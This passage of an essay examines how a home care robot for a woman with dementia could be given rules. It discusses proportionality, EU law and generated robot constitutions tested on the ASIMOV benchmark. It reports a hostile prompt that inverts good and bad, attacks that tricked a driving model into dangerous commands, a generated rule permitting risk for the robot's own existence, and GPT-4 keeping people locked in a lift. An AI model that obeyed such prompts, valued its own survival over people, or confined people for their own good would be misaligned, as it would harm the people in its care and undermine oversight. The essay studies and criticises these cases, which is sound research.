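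Suppose nothing milder would work. The robot, or someone, then has to weigh her safety against her liberty. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy, whose account of rights Stone Sweet and Mathews discuss, put this step into a formula. If both rights have the same weight in the abstract, it reduces to

$$W=\frac{I_s\,R_s}{I_l\,R_l}$$

Here $I_s$ is how seriously her safety would suffer without the lock, and $I_l$ is how seriously her liberty suffers with it. Alexy grades each as light (1), moderate (2) or serious (4). $R_s$ and $R_l$ measure how reliable the evidence for each harm is, from 1 for certain to ½ for plausible and ¼ for not evidently false. The lock passes if $W$ is greater than 1. If both harms are serious, the confinement is certain and the danger is merely plausible, then

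$$W=\frac{4\times\tfrac12}{4\times1}=0.5$$

and the door stays unlocked. If she has already walked into traffic at night, $R_s$ rises to 1 and so does $W$, which is a tie. But someone who considers a locked door at night only a moderate loss of liberty also gets a tie, without any new evidence. Like Winfield's consequence engine, Alexy's formula needs somebody to supply that score.

In the example, the order fails before the final weighing, because there is no sign that she has wandered and nobody has tried an alarm. This may be the usual pattern. Barak (2012), in *Proportionality stricto sensu (balancing)*, calls the final step the most important. But most measures that fail before Israel's Supreme Court, where he was once president, fail at an earlier step, especially necessity. This is encouraging for robots, because searching for milder alternatives depends more on facts than the final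 weighing does.

Even if the lock passed, it would have to release reliably when a smoke detector sounds, because rule 1 forbids a lock that she cannot open in a fire. The lock might also count as depriving her of liberty, which the Convention allows only in listed cases. One such case is the lawful detention of a person of "unsound mind", but a son's instruction to a robot doesn't make a detention lawful, so rule 2 requires approval from a person with legal authority.

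### The video

The son may want the video to check that his mother is safe, which is a legitimate aim, or to see who visits her, which is much more doubtful. He might also appeal to a right of his own. Bomhoff, a legal scholar at Leiden University, explains that the Convention's main tool for conflicts between individuals is the clause allowing limits on rights to protect "the rights and freedoms of others". The son's right to family life plausibly covers contact with his mother, but less plausibly covers film of her, because the film mostly gives him peace of mind.

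Video helps her only if somebody watches it in time to act, and the son may not open a clip of a midnight fall until breakfast. For most purposes, a short message that she is up and has eaten would be enough, and an alert after a fall would reach him faster than a recording he has to look through. A standing order to send video therefore fails the necessity test. A brief clip might pass if she has fallen and does not answer, because it could show whether she is breathing.

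Rule 3 allows filming if she agrees, and her agreement would settle much of this. But because she has early dementia, she may understand the question and say yes in the morning, then be frightened by the camera in the evening. People could reasonably disagree about whether her considered answer stands or the robot should stop filming whenever she objects. She may also have said yes because she fears that her son will otherwise move her to a care home, and the robot is unlikely to find this out if it asks her in front of him.

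The robot could find some of the missing facts in its own logs, such as whether she left her bed last night and how long she stood at the door. For others it would need documents, such as a power of attorney or a doctor's assessment of which decisions she can make. Only she can say whether she would rather risk the street than live with the lock. Even with all these facts, people would disagree about how much danger an adult may choose for herself and how bad it is for a son to film his mother every night.

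### Who should run the test

According to Stone Sweet and Mathews, some critics of proportionality fear that judges will defer to governments and "balance rights away", while others complain that the test makes judges masters of policy. Stone Sweet and Mathews themselves stress that the test is a procedure and does not dictate correct answers. Tsakyrakis, in *Total Freedom*, argues that it distracts judges from what human rights are fundamentally about.

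Balancing is more likely to erode the woman's rights at home than in court. A court hears both sides and gives its reasons in public, and its decisions can usually be appealed. A robot would run the test at bedtime, relying largely on what the son has told it, and he could return the next evening with a more persuasive account. A more deferential standard would be worse. British courts traditionally struck down an official decision only if no rational decision-maker could have made it. A robot that applied this standard to the son's order would lock the door, because the order is not irrational.

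It therefore seems better for people to do most of the balancing in advance, with the woman present and a doctor or social worker involved, and to give the robot the resulting instruction. The robot might be told to leave the front door unlocked and, if she opens it between ten at night and seven in the morning, to speak to her, offer to go with her and call the neighbour. Following this instruction requires far less judgement than applying rule 2. The robot would fall back on rule 2 only in situations nobody had discussed, and then it should choose the option that restricts her least until it can contact a person.

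### Whether the values are universal

A company that sells the same robot in many countries also has to ask whether the same five rules suit all of them. There is some evidence for a common core of values. In 1948, 48 states voted for the Declaration and none against, although eight abstained. Thomsen (2019), in *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence, Ethics for All*, observes that very different cultures value justice, and argues that self-interest alone should lead any rational agent, human or robot, to avoid strongly destructive acts, because in a finite world the damage comes back to whoever caused it. The article is a short opinion piece without survey data, and self-interest would do little to protect a woman with dementia, who is in no position to hurt anyone back. But hardly anyone, anywhere, wants to be trapped in a burning house or humiliated by a machine, so Rules 1 and 5 would probably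 find support almost everywhere.

Rules 2 and 3 are more open to dispute. Thomsen concedes that different groups consider very different behaviour ethical. Kiškis (2023), in *Legal framework for the coexistence of humans and conscious AI*, warns that human-centred ethics can perpetuate the biases of the history, culture and politics that shaped it. Kiškis is mainly concerned with the interests of future conscious machines, but the warning also applies between human societies. Rule 3 assumes that information about the woman is hers to share or withhold. In some families, adult children consider it their duty to watch over an ageing parent and pass on news of her, and the woman may have done the same for her own mother. A rule that treats her son as an outsider could seem cold to both of them.

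A defender of universal rights can accept all this and still object to letting custom decide. A practice can be customary without the person on the receiving end accepting it, and the family member who appeals to custom often has more power. Here the son gives the orders. If the family's way of life matters, so does her view of it, and someone has to ask her.

European human rights law takes a middle position. The European Court of Human Rights allows each state a "margin of appreciation", a discretion that, according to the Council of Europe, recognises that local solutions may differ with social circumstances. The court supervises and limits this discretion, and a state has a stronger claim to it where practice varies widely across Europe than where the state departs from a consensus. The balance can also shift as social attitudes change.

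A robot maker could copy this structure. Rules 1 and 5 would be the same in every country, and no customer could switch them off. Local rules would determine who may receive news of her, whether a camera in the living room is acceptable, and whose approval counts under rule 2. But I think households shouldn't choose these settings themselves unless somebody outside the household can review their choices, as the court does for states.

 

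### What a thousand Americans proposed

Developers can ask people which values they share instead of guessing. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project did this in Collective Constitutional AI. According to He and colleagues, about 1,000 US adults used an online platform, Polis, to propose principles for an AI system or vote on existing ones. They submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The statements that reached a threshold of consensus within the opinion groups that emerged became the "public constitution". The developers then reworded these statements so that a model could use them in training to choose between two responses.

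The proposals contradicted each other. One participant wanted AI to put the common good above individual preferences, and another wanted it to put personal responsibility and individual liberty first. One wanted AI to be "intensely honest" at all times, and another wanted it always to take people's feelings into account. These two rules conflict when a woman with dementia asks the care robot where her late husband is. One participant asked for acceptance of all races, ages, religions and sexual orientations, while another wanted no training in the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Participants also disagreed about whether AI should have emotions.

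Some proposals were unserious or harmful, even though the organisers screened them. One was that the AI should protect its own existence at all costs, which is Asimov's Third Law without its limits. Another was that it should behave like a toxic person who does not care about humanity. The developers filtered out many such statements, but He and colleagues find that conflicts remained, for example between being as helpful as possible and being safe. They also note that the process offered no reliable way to tell a bad-faith proposal from an unpopular but legitimate minority view.

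In another experiment, participants chose rules for AI without knowing how the rules would affect them personally, a set-up based on the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". Not knowing this made them more concerned with fairness and more willing to protect the worst-off. This may be the better method for a care robot, since most people who vote on its rules will not have dementia, though some will develop it later.

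Consultation can show which rules people would accept, but a majority in favour of filming elderly parents would not remove this woman's right to privacy. A sample from one country also cannot show that a value is universal. Broad agreement on a rule's wording may not extend to how it should be applied, since language models often reach different verdicts when they judge the same responses by the same rule on equality.

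### What European law requires

Some of these choices are becoming legal duties in the European Union. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. It places duties on providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and on deployers, who use them professionally. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because technical standards were late. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives these dates.

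| Date of application | Rules |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's general rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Further bans, including on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses that the Act lists |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The list of high-risk uses does not mention care robots by name, so they are more likely to count as high-risk through product law, where much depends on whether the AI is a "safety component". The amended Act excludes AI that serves only convenience or user assistance, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A planner that can lock a woman in during a fire would seem to qualify, but one that only sends videos to her son would not, even if it seriously invades her privacy.

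Most of the Act might not apply directly even to a high-risk planner, because the amendment moved machinery to a part of the Act under which only a few provisions do. In exchange, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's separate machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* calls them "health and safety requirements", although they must also reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act and give consistent protection. How far they will protect privacy or liberty depends on how the Commission drafts them. Until they apply, the existing essential health and safety requirements for machines still apply in full, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. Makers have little technical guidance on the AI part. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October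 2026 they had published one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management.

The duty closest to the proportionality test is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act. It applies to certain deployers of the listed high-risk uses, mainly public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. It takes effect on 2 December 2027, with the other rules for those uses. A city that used a listed system to decide who receives home care might have to carry out an assessment. The son would not, because the Act does not count private users as deployers.

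The most important law for the video is the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018 and remains in force alongside the AI Act. It exempts purely personal or household activity, which may cover a son who watches clips of his mother on his phone. The exemption does not cover a company that stores or processes those clips for him, so the robot's maker may have legal duties towards the woman even if her son has none.

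## Writing and revising the rule set

The five draft rules for the care robot started from the Universal Declaration and one imagined household. Someone who drafts this way can give a reason for every rule but can think of only a limited number of situations. Engineers at Google DeepMind have tried both this method and the alternative, which is to collect a very large number of situations and have a language model write rules to fit them.

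### AutoRT's nine rules

The constitution that Ahn and colleagues wrote for their office robots has nine rules, including one requiring the robot to follow a human command if given one. The first three are Asimov's laws with two changes. The First Law no longer covers harm through inaction, because these robots could do so little on their own. Self-protection also comes before obedience, because the team thought its robots needed more protection from people's requests than people needed from the robots. Under these rules, the robot Speedy in Asimov's "Runaround" would have had no dilemma. It would have stayed away from the selenium pool, and no rule would have required it to rescue Powell from the heat.

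Both changes make sense for a robot that picks up sponges in an office kitchen, but they would leave serious gaps in the woman's house. A robot that found her on the bathroom floor could drive past without breaking any of the nine rules. Another rule, against tasks involving humans, animals or other living things, would even forbid it to help her up. The care robot's draft rule 4 requires it to stay with her and call for help, because the drafter was thinking about an old woman living alone.

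Ahn and colleagues first tested their rules on 64 ordinary scenes. A language model with the rules in its prompt proposed 259 tasks, and people judged 228 acceptable (88%). The filter, a second call to a language model, then rejected 17 of the 31 unacceptable tasks and 28 acceptable ones, which raised the acceptable share of the remaining tasks to 93%. The model had proposed all 14 remaining unacceptable tasks for a person to do by remote control, and the operators refused them.

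For a harder test, the team set up five scenes with things the robot should leave alone, such as people, sharp objects and lifelike toy animals. They then removed the rules from one or both steps.

| Rules when proposing tasks | Rules when filtering them | Safe tasks among those left |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5 of 34 (15%) |
| No | Yes | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Yes | No | 26 of 39 (67%) |
| Yes | Yes | 25 of 30 (83%) |

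They also tried a prompt that asked for dangerous tasks and gave examples such as poking someone with a pen. The filter caught 4 of the 36 unsafe proposals without the rules and 34 with them. A page of plain English made a large difference to this model, although five scenes is a small sample and a sixth of the tasks that passed both steps were still unsafe. As further protection, staff removed dangerous objects from the rooms beforehand, and somebody kept each robot in sight unless a barrier surrounded it.

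### From a photograph to a rule

Sermanet and colleagues, two of whom had worked on AutoRT, thought a hand-written list too limited for all the rare situations a robot might meet. They wanted rules grounded in such situations, but nobody can safely stage a toddler reaching into a robot's gripper a thousand times. So they had AI models invent the scenes. Their method turns one photograph into several rules:

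1. Take a frame from a video of everyday chores, which robots and people with head-mounted cameras recorded in homes and offices. Nothing in it is dangerous.
2. Ask a vision-language model for a change that would make the scene risky, and have an image generator paint it in. In one example, the model asked for a chainsaw on a table.
3. Show the new picture to the vision-language model and have it invent several roles for the robot, with desirable, neutral and undesirable instructions for each. A robot butler clearing the table should put the chainsaw away and should not swing it around. A demolition robot may use it to cut off a table leg.
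4. In the same step, have the model write rules that would prevent the undesirable instructions and favour the desirable ones. From the chainsaw picture it wrote that the robot must never point a running chainsaw at any living being.

Sermanet and colleagues compare the second step to nightmares, which some researchers believe let people rehearse rare dangers. The third step matters because the same movement can be right for one robot and wrong for another. Repeating the process over many frames produced 11,080 pictures and about 288,000 instructions for the part of the data that supplied the rules.

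Written rules are useful even though Gemini 1.5 Pro, the vision-language model that came up with the dangers and wrote the rules, must already have been able to recognize that chainsaws are dangerous. Sermanet and colleagues reply that other models may not recognize this, especially the small ones that robots need for quick reactions. A written set also gives every model the same standard, and people can read and change it. However, the set can cover only dangers that Gemini was able to come up with.

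The choice of photographs also limits the rules. If someone starts with a picture of the woman's hallway and the model adds her at the front door in her nightdress, the model might well write a rule about people wandering out in the cold. But no picture shows whether she has agreed to have the door locked, or whether her son has legal authority over her affairs.

### Merging thousands of rules

Most of the rules this process produces repeat each other. The simplest remedy is to draw a few at random, though they may not cover enough. Sermanet and colleagues also had a language model sort 765 rules by theme and summarise them in 306 lines, under headings such as fire safety and electrical safety. Their best results came from a third method, merging, which adds rules one at a time.

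*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), a companion study that takes its situations from science fiction, describes the merging procedure. A language model first checks a candidate rule for ethical problems, and the program discards the rule if the model finds any. The model then compares the candidate with each rule already in the set. If two rules overlap, only the more important one stays. If the candidate overlaps with none of them, it joins the set. At the end, the model sorts the rules by importance.

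The study's program selected 128 rules from a pool of 13,265. Along the way it rejected 1,446 candidates for overlap and 579 for ethical problems. These figures imply that it had considered roughly 2,150 rules when the set was full and had accepted about 6% of them. It never considered the other 11,000, and a different random order would have produced a different constitution.

Merging also compares only two rules at a time, a limitation noted in the study, so it can miss conflicts among three. Suppose the care robot must never leave her alone outdoors, never stop her from going out, and never leave the house itself. It can obey any two of these rules, but if she walks out of the door, it cannot obey all three.

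Sermanet and colleagues print a merged set of 32 rules from the edited photographs. Four require the robot to follow protocols, in slightly different words. One forbids it to put the wrong things in a compost bin, which probably reflects the offices where some of the videos came from. None mentions privacy or anyone's freedom to leave a building. A rule to follow instructions carefully would, if anything, favour the son. The longer set of 64 is better because it includes rules to respect people's privacy and obtain consent before acting.

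### Amending a rule by breaking it

Short rules have exceptions that their writers did not foresee, so Sermanet and colleagues also automated the search for them. A language model generates a situation in which following the rule would lead to a bad result, then rewrites the rule to handle it. The model repeats this until it finds no more such cases or reaches a set number of rounds. Given Asimov's First Law, the model produced the example of a robot surgeon that refuses to perform a life-saving operation because cutting the patient would injure a human being. It then amended the law to tell the robot to minimise harm.

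The same procedure would work on a rule for the care robot, such as "Never send anyone video of the woman." If she falls and a paramedic on the phone asks to see her, the rule needs an amendment that allows video for the emergency services. Her son could then call and pretend to be a paramedic, so a second amendment requires the robot to have placed the call itself. Both amendments close a real gap, but they make the rule three times as long, and each exception gives someone something new to exploit.

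In the science-fiction study, the model lists ethical problems with a rule instead of inventing a story. One rule, derived from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, forbade a robot to start violence against humans except in immediate self-defence. The model listed the exception as a loophole. After five amendments, the rule forbade self-defence whenever it might harm a human.

Amended rules grow quickly. A merged set of 128 rules from photographs grew from about 12,500 characters to 297,982, or roughly 50,000 words, after ten rounds of amendment. Sermanet and colleagues found that ten rounds tended to make rules general as well as wordy, so that different rules came to resemble each other, which undoes some of the merging. They suggest that future work should examine the whole set at once and look for conflicts while amending it.

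### How the rule sets compared

To compare constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues built the first ASIMOV benchmark (later followed by ASIMOV-2.0 and ASIMOV-Agentic), a set of test questions about everyday scenes, injuries and dilemmas. The scenes come from the edited photographs, excluding those used to generate the rules. The injury questions come from US hospital reports, such as one about a 19-year-old who grabbed a hot flat iron. The dilemmas come partly from science fiction and partly from the cases the model invented to break rules. People labelled 1,140 of the proposed actions as desirable or undesirable.

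The team tested 339 constitutions with Gemini 1.5 Pro and scored each by its agreement rate, first with a normal prompt and then with a hostile one. The hostile prompt told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad, but to strictly follow its constitution if it had one.

| Rule set | Length in characters | Normal prompt | Hostile prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
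| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| "Do what a good person would do", amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| Nine principles adapted from Anthropic | 559 | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, merged and amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from photographs, merged and amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

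Asimov invented his laws for stories about how they go wrong, yet they did slightly better than no rules under the normal prompt. The long generated set did better still, beating no rules by 4.1 points, and its advantage was far larger under the hostile prompt.

The last column supplies the published headline of 84.3%, which also leads the summary of the version that Sermanet and colleagues presented at the Conference on Robot Learning in September 2025. A simple average assumes that the robot spends half its time under a hostile prompt. If the actual share is $p$, a rule set with a normal score $N$ and a hostile score $H$ should get

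$$S=(1-p)\,N+p\,H$$

When $p$ is zero, the "good person" rules score 88.8%, compared with 87.7% for a set more than 300 times as long. The long set scores higher once $p$ passes about 5%. That crossover is rough, because with 1,140 labels either normal score could be off by about two points by chance. Choosing the best of 339 sets on the same questions also makes the winner look somewhat better than it is.

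The hostile prompt is also unusual, because somebody who wanted the care robot to misbehave would probably not remind it to follow its constitution. The test therefore measures how much guidance the rules provide when the model's judgement is unreliable, which is how Sermanet and colleagues interpret the average. It is much weaker evidence that the rules would work against a real attacker.

### A different question for the model without rules

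The comparison with "no rules" is less fair than it appears in the table. The team asked the model with a constitution whether an instruction violated that constitution, but asked the model without one whether the instruction was undesirable. Sermanet and colleagues note that the second question is more ambiguous and puts the model without rules at a disadvantage.

The difference matters most under the hostile prompt. A model told that good is bad, and then asked whether something is undesirable, will answer wrongly if it obeys. With perfect obedience it would have scored about 16%, the reverse of its normal 83.6%. It actually scored 33.6%, which means it partly ignored the instruction. A model with a constitution could still compare the action with the text, whatever it had been told about good and bad.

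The team also asked the violation question with a constitution that stated only that there were no rules to follow, which scored 64.8% and 37.7%. This isn't a fair baseline either, because strictly speaking no action can violate it. Comparing two real constitutions avoids this problem. The long set scores 2.6 points higher than the Three Laws under the normal prompt and 15.8 points higher under the hostile one.

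The results also depend on the model. On the hospital injury questions, the Three Laws lowered Gemini's score from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised the score of GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, from 90.6% to 92.0%. A generated set of only six rules gave both models their best scores, 94.7% for Gemini and 93.2% for GPT-4 Turbo. The rules came from photographs of chores, so it is encouraging that they helped with injuries from a different source.

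### When amending makes rules worse

Amending helped most of the generated sets. Five rounds raised the average score of a 32-rule set from 68.7% to 80.6%, and five more raised it to 81.3%. But the score for the Three Laws fell from 75.1% to 69.7% after one round and to 67.7% after ten.

Most of that loss came under the hostile prompt, where the score fell by 11 points, compared with less than 4 under the normal one. The surgeon example suggests a reason. Whether a robot has injured someone is largely a question of fact, but judging whether it has minimised harm requires the model to decide what counts as harm and how much weight to give each kind. A model that has swapped good and bad will get this wrong. The generated sets may have avoided this problem because they already contained so many concrete statements, but the experiment did not test this.

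Even the eventual winner's average fell from 74.5% to 72.5% after the first round, then rose to 79.2% after the second. A developer who uses this method has to test the rules again after every round, because an amendment that sounds sensible may not improve them.

### Rules from 824 works of science fiction

Science fiction is full of betrayals, coups and conflicts of loyalty, which rarely appear in photographs of kitchens. Sermanet and colleagues asked a language model to list films, television series, novels and scientific books in which a robot or AI makes an important decision, and it listed 824. The model then described each decision from memory, invented better and worse alternatives, and wrote rules to prevent the bad ones. This produced 13,265 rules, and 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.

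The model never consulted the works and sometimes got them wrong. In its version of *The Terminator*, the computer Skynet attacks humanity to preserve the planet, but in the film it acts to save itself. The study argues that these errors hardly matter, since an invented dilemma can be as difficult as one recalled accurately.

To test the rules, three people labelled answers to 51 questions from six works, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *WALL-E* and "Runaround". The main results use only the 189 answers that all three labelled the same way, which probably makes the test easier. In the original stories, the machines' decisions matched the human labels 21.2% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro without rules reached 79.4%, and the best score with a constitution was 95.8%.

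The study's summary attributes this rise to generated constitutions, but in its results table the 95.8% is the score of Asimov's Three Laws after one automatic amendment. Under the hostile prompt, the amended laws scored only 45.0%, compared with 70.9% for Asimov's original text. Among the sets generated from science fiction, the best score under the normal prompt was 94.2%, for 32 rules drawn at random and neither merged nor amended. The set most resilient to the hostile prompt had 128 merged rules and ten rounds of amendments. It scored 91.5% under the normal prompt and 92.3% under the hostile one.

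| Rule set in the science-fiction test | Normal prompt | Hostile prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Three Laws | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Three Laws, amended once | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| 32 generated rules, drawn at random | 94.2% | 78.3% |
| 128 generated rules, merged and amended ten times | 91.5% | 92.3% |

Rules from science fiction also did well on the ASIMOV benchmark, where the best set of them averaged 83.6%. These rules may have had some advantage, because part of the benchmark consists of the same science-fiction questions.

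For the care robot, these rules are more useful than the ones from photographs, which would make a robot careful with chainsaws but don't forbid locking someone in. One merged set of about 60 rules forbids the robot to use surveillance to control people, collect data without their explicit consent, obey blindly, or make decisions for others without their input. These rules would give the robot grounds to question both of the son's orders. They probably mention consent because the model wrote them to prevent the plots of stories about machines, in which the machine often watches or confines people for their own good.

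### Short rules or long ones

A short general rule leaves the model to interpret it. "Do no harm" scored 86.3% under the normal prompt, better than Asimov's laws, but its three words contain little information about harm, so the score mainly reflects values that Gemini already had from its training. A developer who gives the care robot this rule is trusting the company that trained its model to have the right idea of what harms an old woman, including whether a locked door harms her.

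A specific rule depends less on those values. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not leave a fenced area. Even a model with corrupted ideas of good and bad can detect whether the robot is inside the fence. The draft instruction for the woman's front door at night is similarly specific. But specific rules also apply where nobody wanted them, as when a rule about fragile items led the model to object to slicing a banana.

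One generated rule told a robot to avoid touching door handles without adult supervision. Sermanet and colleagues point out that a hospital might want this rule, but that elsewhere it would make a robot nearly useless. In the woman's house, it would stop the robot from locking her in, but also from opening the door for her in a fire. The researchers conclude that no set of rules suits every setting, and that people have to edit a generated constitution before using it.

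Nobody can properly review a rule set of 300,000 characters. A careful reader might get through it in a few days, but would struggle to notice that a clause on one page contradicts an exception 80 pages earlier. The robot also has to process the whole text at every check, which slows it down.

Testing doesn't make up for the lack of a reader. In a separate experiment, Sermanet and colleagues took seven driving situations in which attackers had already tricked a model into giving a dangerous command, and had a second model check the command. With 24 generated rules that had gone through two rounds of amendment, the second model caught all seven. One of those rules puts safety first "unless a greater good for humanity or for my own existence" justifies more risk. Few people would knowingly give a robot permission to endanger others for the sake of its own survival, but the perfect score gives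 no hint that the clause is there. (Rules were not essential to that score. The second model also caught all seven without any, once its prompt asked it to reason through examples first and reminded it that the scene was real.)

A set of moderate length seems better. The 32 science-fiction rules with two rounds of amendments averaged 82.3%, only two points below the winner. They are about 2,000 words long, so a family, a doctor and a lawyer could discuss them in an afternoon. People can also combine parts of generated sets by hand. The researchers combined some of their best-performing constitutions into one with four entries and under 2,800 characters. It averaged 77.1%, slightly better than the Three Laws, and is much easier to check than the winner.

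These scores may not apply to current robots. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, and a newer model with better judgement would probably gain less from rules under a normal prompt. It might also follow a long text more reliably. Sermanet and colleagues intended their generated constitutions for research only, not for any use that requires safety guarantees.

For the care robot, I think people should write the rules and use the generator to find their weaknesses. The drafters would keep the five rules, have a model invent a few hundred cases where they fail, and decide for themselves which cases deserve an amendment. The woman could take part in that discussion while her dementia is still mild. The agreed rules also need protection from later changes. Sermanet and colleagues suggest using a hash of the approved text in a server check like the one Vanderelst and Winfield considered. A hash is a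 short code that changes if anyone alters even one letter. If the son deleted the filming rule one evening, the robot would detect that its constitution was no longer the one the family had approved.

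## How the robot's model interprets a rule

The planner has to decide what the words of the care robot's rules cover, even when a hash shows that nobody has altered them. Under draft rule 2, the robot must not stop the woman from leaving the house unless certain conditions hold. Locking the front door clearly counts as stopping her. It is less clear whether the robot stops her if it parks in the hallway, keeps quiet about where her keys are, or tells her that it is raining.

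A drafter could add a sentence about each of these cases, and some of those sentences would be worth adding, but each would give the robot's model more words to interpret.

### Wittgenstein's number series

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein made this point with an arithmetic example, which Seo and Thorson retell in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*. A teacher shows a child the series 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and asks her to go on in the same way. She writes 12, 14, 16, 18, 20. When the teacher asks her to start at 1000, she writes 1000, 1004, 1008. The teacher objects, and the child replies that she did the same as before, because her rule was to add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that.

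Her earlier answers don't contradict this, since any finite list of examples fits infinitely many rules. The teacher could say "always add 2", but the child could interpret those words in an unexpected way too. Writing the rule as a computer program doesn't solve the problem either, because somebody has to interpret the programming language, and the machine that runs the program can malfunction. Wittgenstein concluded that no rule contains the criteria for its own application.

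Badea and Artus (2021) argue in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem* that a clever machine may interpret a rule in a way that fits the words but that its makers would never accept. In an example they borrow, a machine with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into a grin. They add that the danger grows with the machine's power to affect the world. A robot with a door key can lock someone in if it misinterprets a rule, while a chess program that misinterprets its goal harms nobody.

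This argument shows only that the text of a rule can't guarantee the right interpretation, not that misinterpretation is common. Nearly every child who learns to add 2 writes 1002 after 1000, and so does a language model. Finding out how often models misinterpret rules takes experiments.

### Vehicles in the park

In 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a by-law that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly applies to a car, but may or may not apply to a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart said that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases around it. He later called this feature of language "open texture". A judge deciding a case in the penumbra has to make a choice that the word's definition does not settle.

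Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied that even the core depends on what the rule is for. Suppose veterans want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but few people would think the by-law was meant to keep it out.

Both problems affect the care robot. Draft rule 5 forbids it to humiliate the woman. Mocking her clearly counts as humiliation, but correcting her memory in front of visitors is a borderline case. Draft rule 3 forbids filming her unless she has agreed or is in danger. The robot steers by camera, so it literally films her whenever she is in the room. Someone who knows the rule's purpose will understand that the robot may still use its cameras to steer.

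### Values outside the rules

Badea and Artus argue that people interpret rules by values that the rules don't contain. Their main example is the "flying wedge" from the early decades of American football, in which players linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. No rule forbade it, but it was dangerous and made the game dull, so the authorities banned it. Since the rules never mentioned skill or flair, the people who changed them must have relied on values from outside the rules. Some may not have known how much they cared about skill and flair until the wedge threatened both.

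An extra rule such as "interpret the rules artistically" would itself need interpretation, and so would any rule about how to interpret that one. Badea and Artus think moral rules have the same problem. A rule to produce the greatest happiness does not settle whether happiness means pleasure, wellbeing or something else, so whoever follows it has to decide.

They suggest giving machines explicit values that take priority over practical goals. Some of these would be "relational", such as being trusted by a particular person, because the machine could measure its success by that person's opinion. This would be risky in the woman's house, since a person with dementia may come to trust a robot that flatters and misleads her. Words like "honesty" also have debatable cases. The argument is more convincing as a warning to people who draft rules, because they usually don't control the values a language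 model will use to interpret their words.

### Three difficulties from the laws of war

In *LAWS and the Law*, Schieman (2024) asks what an autonomous weapon would need in order to follow the laws of war, and describes three difficulties that also apply to a home robot.

Rules differ in how specific they are. A computer command is so specific that anyone who understands it knows how to apply it. "Treat people with respect" is so general that it implies countless narrower rules. Laws range between these extremes, and some permit things while others forbid them. The care robot's instructions are just as mixed. "Leave the front door unlocked" is almost a command, but "never humiliate her" covers situations that nobody has listed.

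Communities also differ in how they understand the words in a rule. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, for example, requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses in operations at sea or in the air. Depending on how high a standard "reasonable" sets, this rule could be very strict or restrict hardly anything. The words "serious" and "milder" in the care robot's draft rules can be interpreted differently too.

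The last difficulty is that people rarely apply one rule alone. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". Lawyers have generally taken this to prohibit wartime assassination, but someone who read only that sentence might not guess so. To apply the rule correctly, a soldier or a machine has to know the surrounding law and how lawyers have interpreted it over time.

### How people manage

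Schieman accepts that most soldiers follow the law without solving any of these philosophical problems. Seo and Thorson explain why with Wittgenstein's own answer, that following a rule is a shared practice, which a child learns by trying examples while others correct her. If others couldn't correct her, there would be no difference between following a rule and merely believing that she follows it.

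Seo and Thorson doubt that this helps much with ethical rules for AI, because people may not agree on whose judgement counts. They also object that language models learn from a fixed body of text and not from people who correct them as they speak. They were writing about GPT-3 and similar models. Developers have since added a lot of correction to training, but most of it comes from people who will never meet the woman. Nunes and Antunes (2024) are more optimistic in *Machines of Meaning*. They argue that symbols get their meaning from experience of how a community uses them, and that a machine with the right connections to the world could in principle take part.

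A household robot has some of those connections. It could notice that the woman falls silent when it corrects her in front of visitors, and a friend could tell it that she finds this humiliating. Her son could also teach it that a locked door does her no harm, so it matters who is allowed to correct the robot.

Schieman also considers whether a robot needs to follow rules or only to behave as if it did. He worries that a machine trained on examples of lawful conduct would learn only an approximation of the law. It might learn to avoid attacking civilians in most circumstances, although the rule has no exceptions. Putting a constitution in the robot's prompt partly addresses this concern because the model then has the actual words, but it may still give them less weight than intended.

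Legal systems have further ways to limit disagreement. Higher laws override lower ones, and courts in common-law countries follow earlier decisions. Judges can strike down laws that are too vague and reject absurd interpretations. Legislatures also leave records of what they were trying to achieve. AI developers have adopted law-like rules with few of these safeguards, as He and colleagues point out. The family could easily copy two of them by keeping a file, which the planner could read along with the rules, that gives the reason for each rule and records how they settled hard cases.

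### What counted as harm in the lift

GPT-4 was interpreting Asimov's First Law when it kept a couple locked in a lift to protect them from a virus. The law does not rank kinds of harm, so the model had to rank them itself, and it treated infection as worse than confinement.

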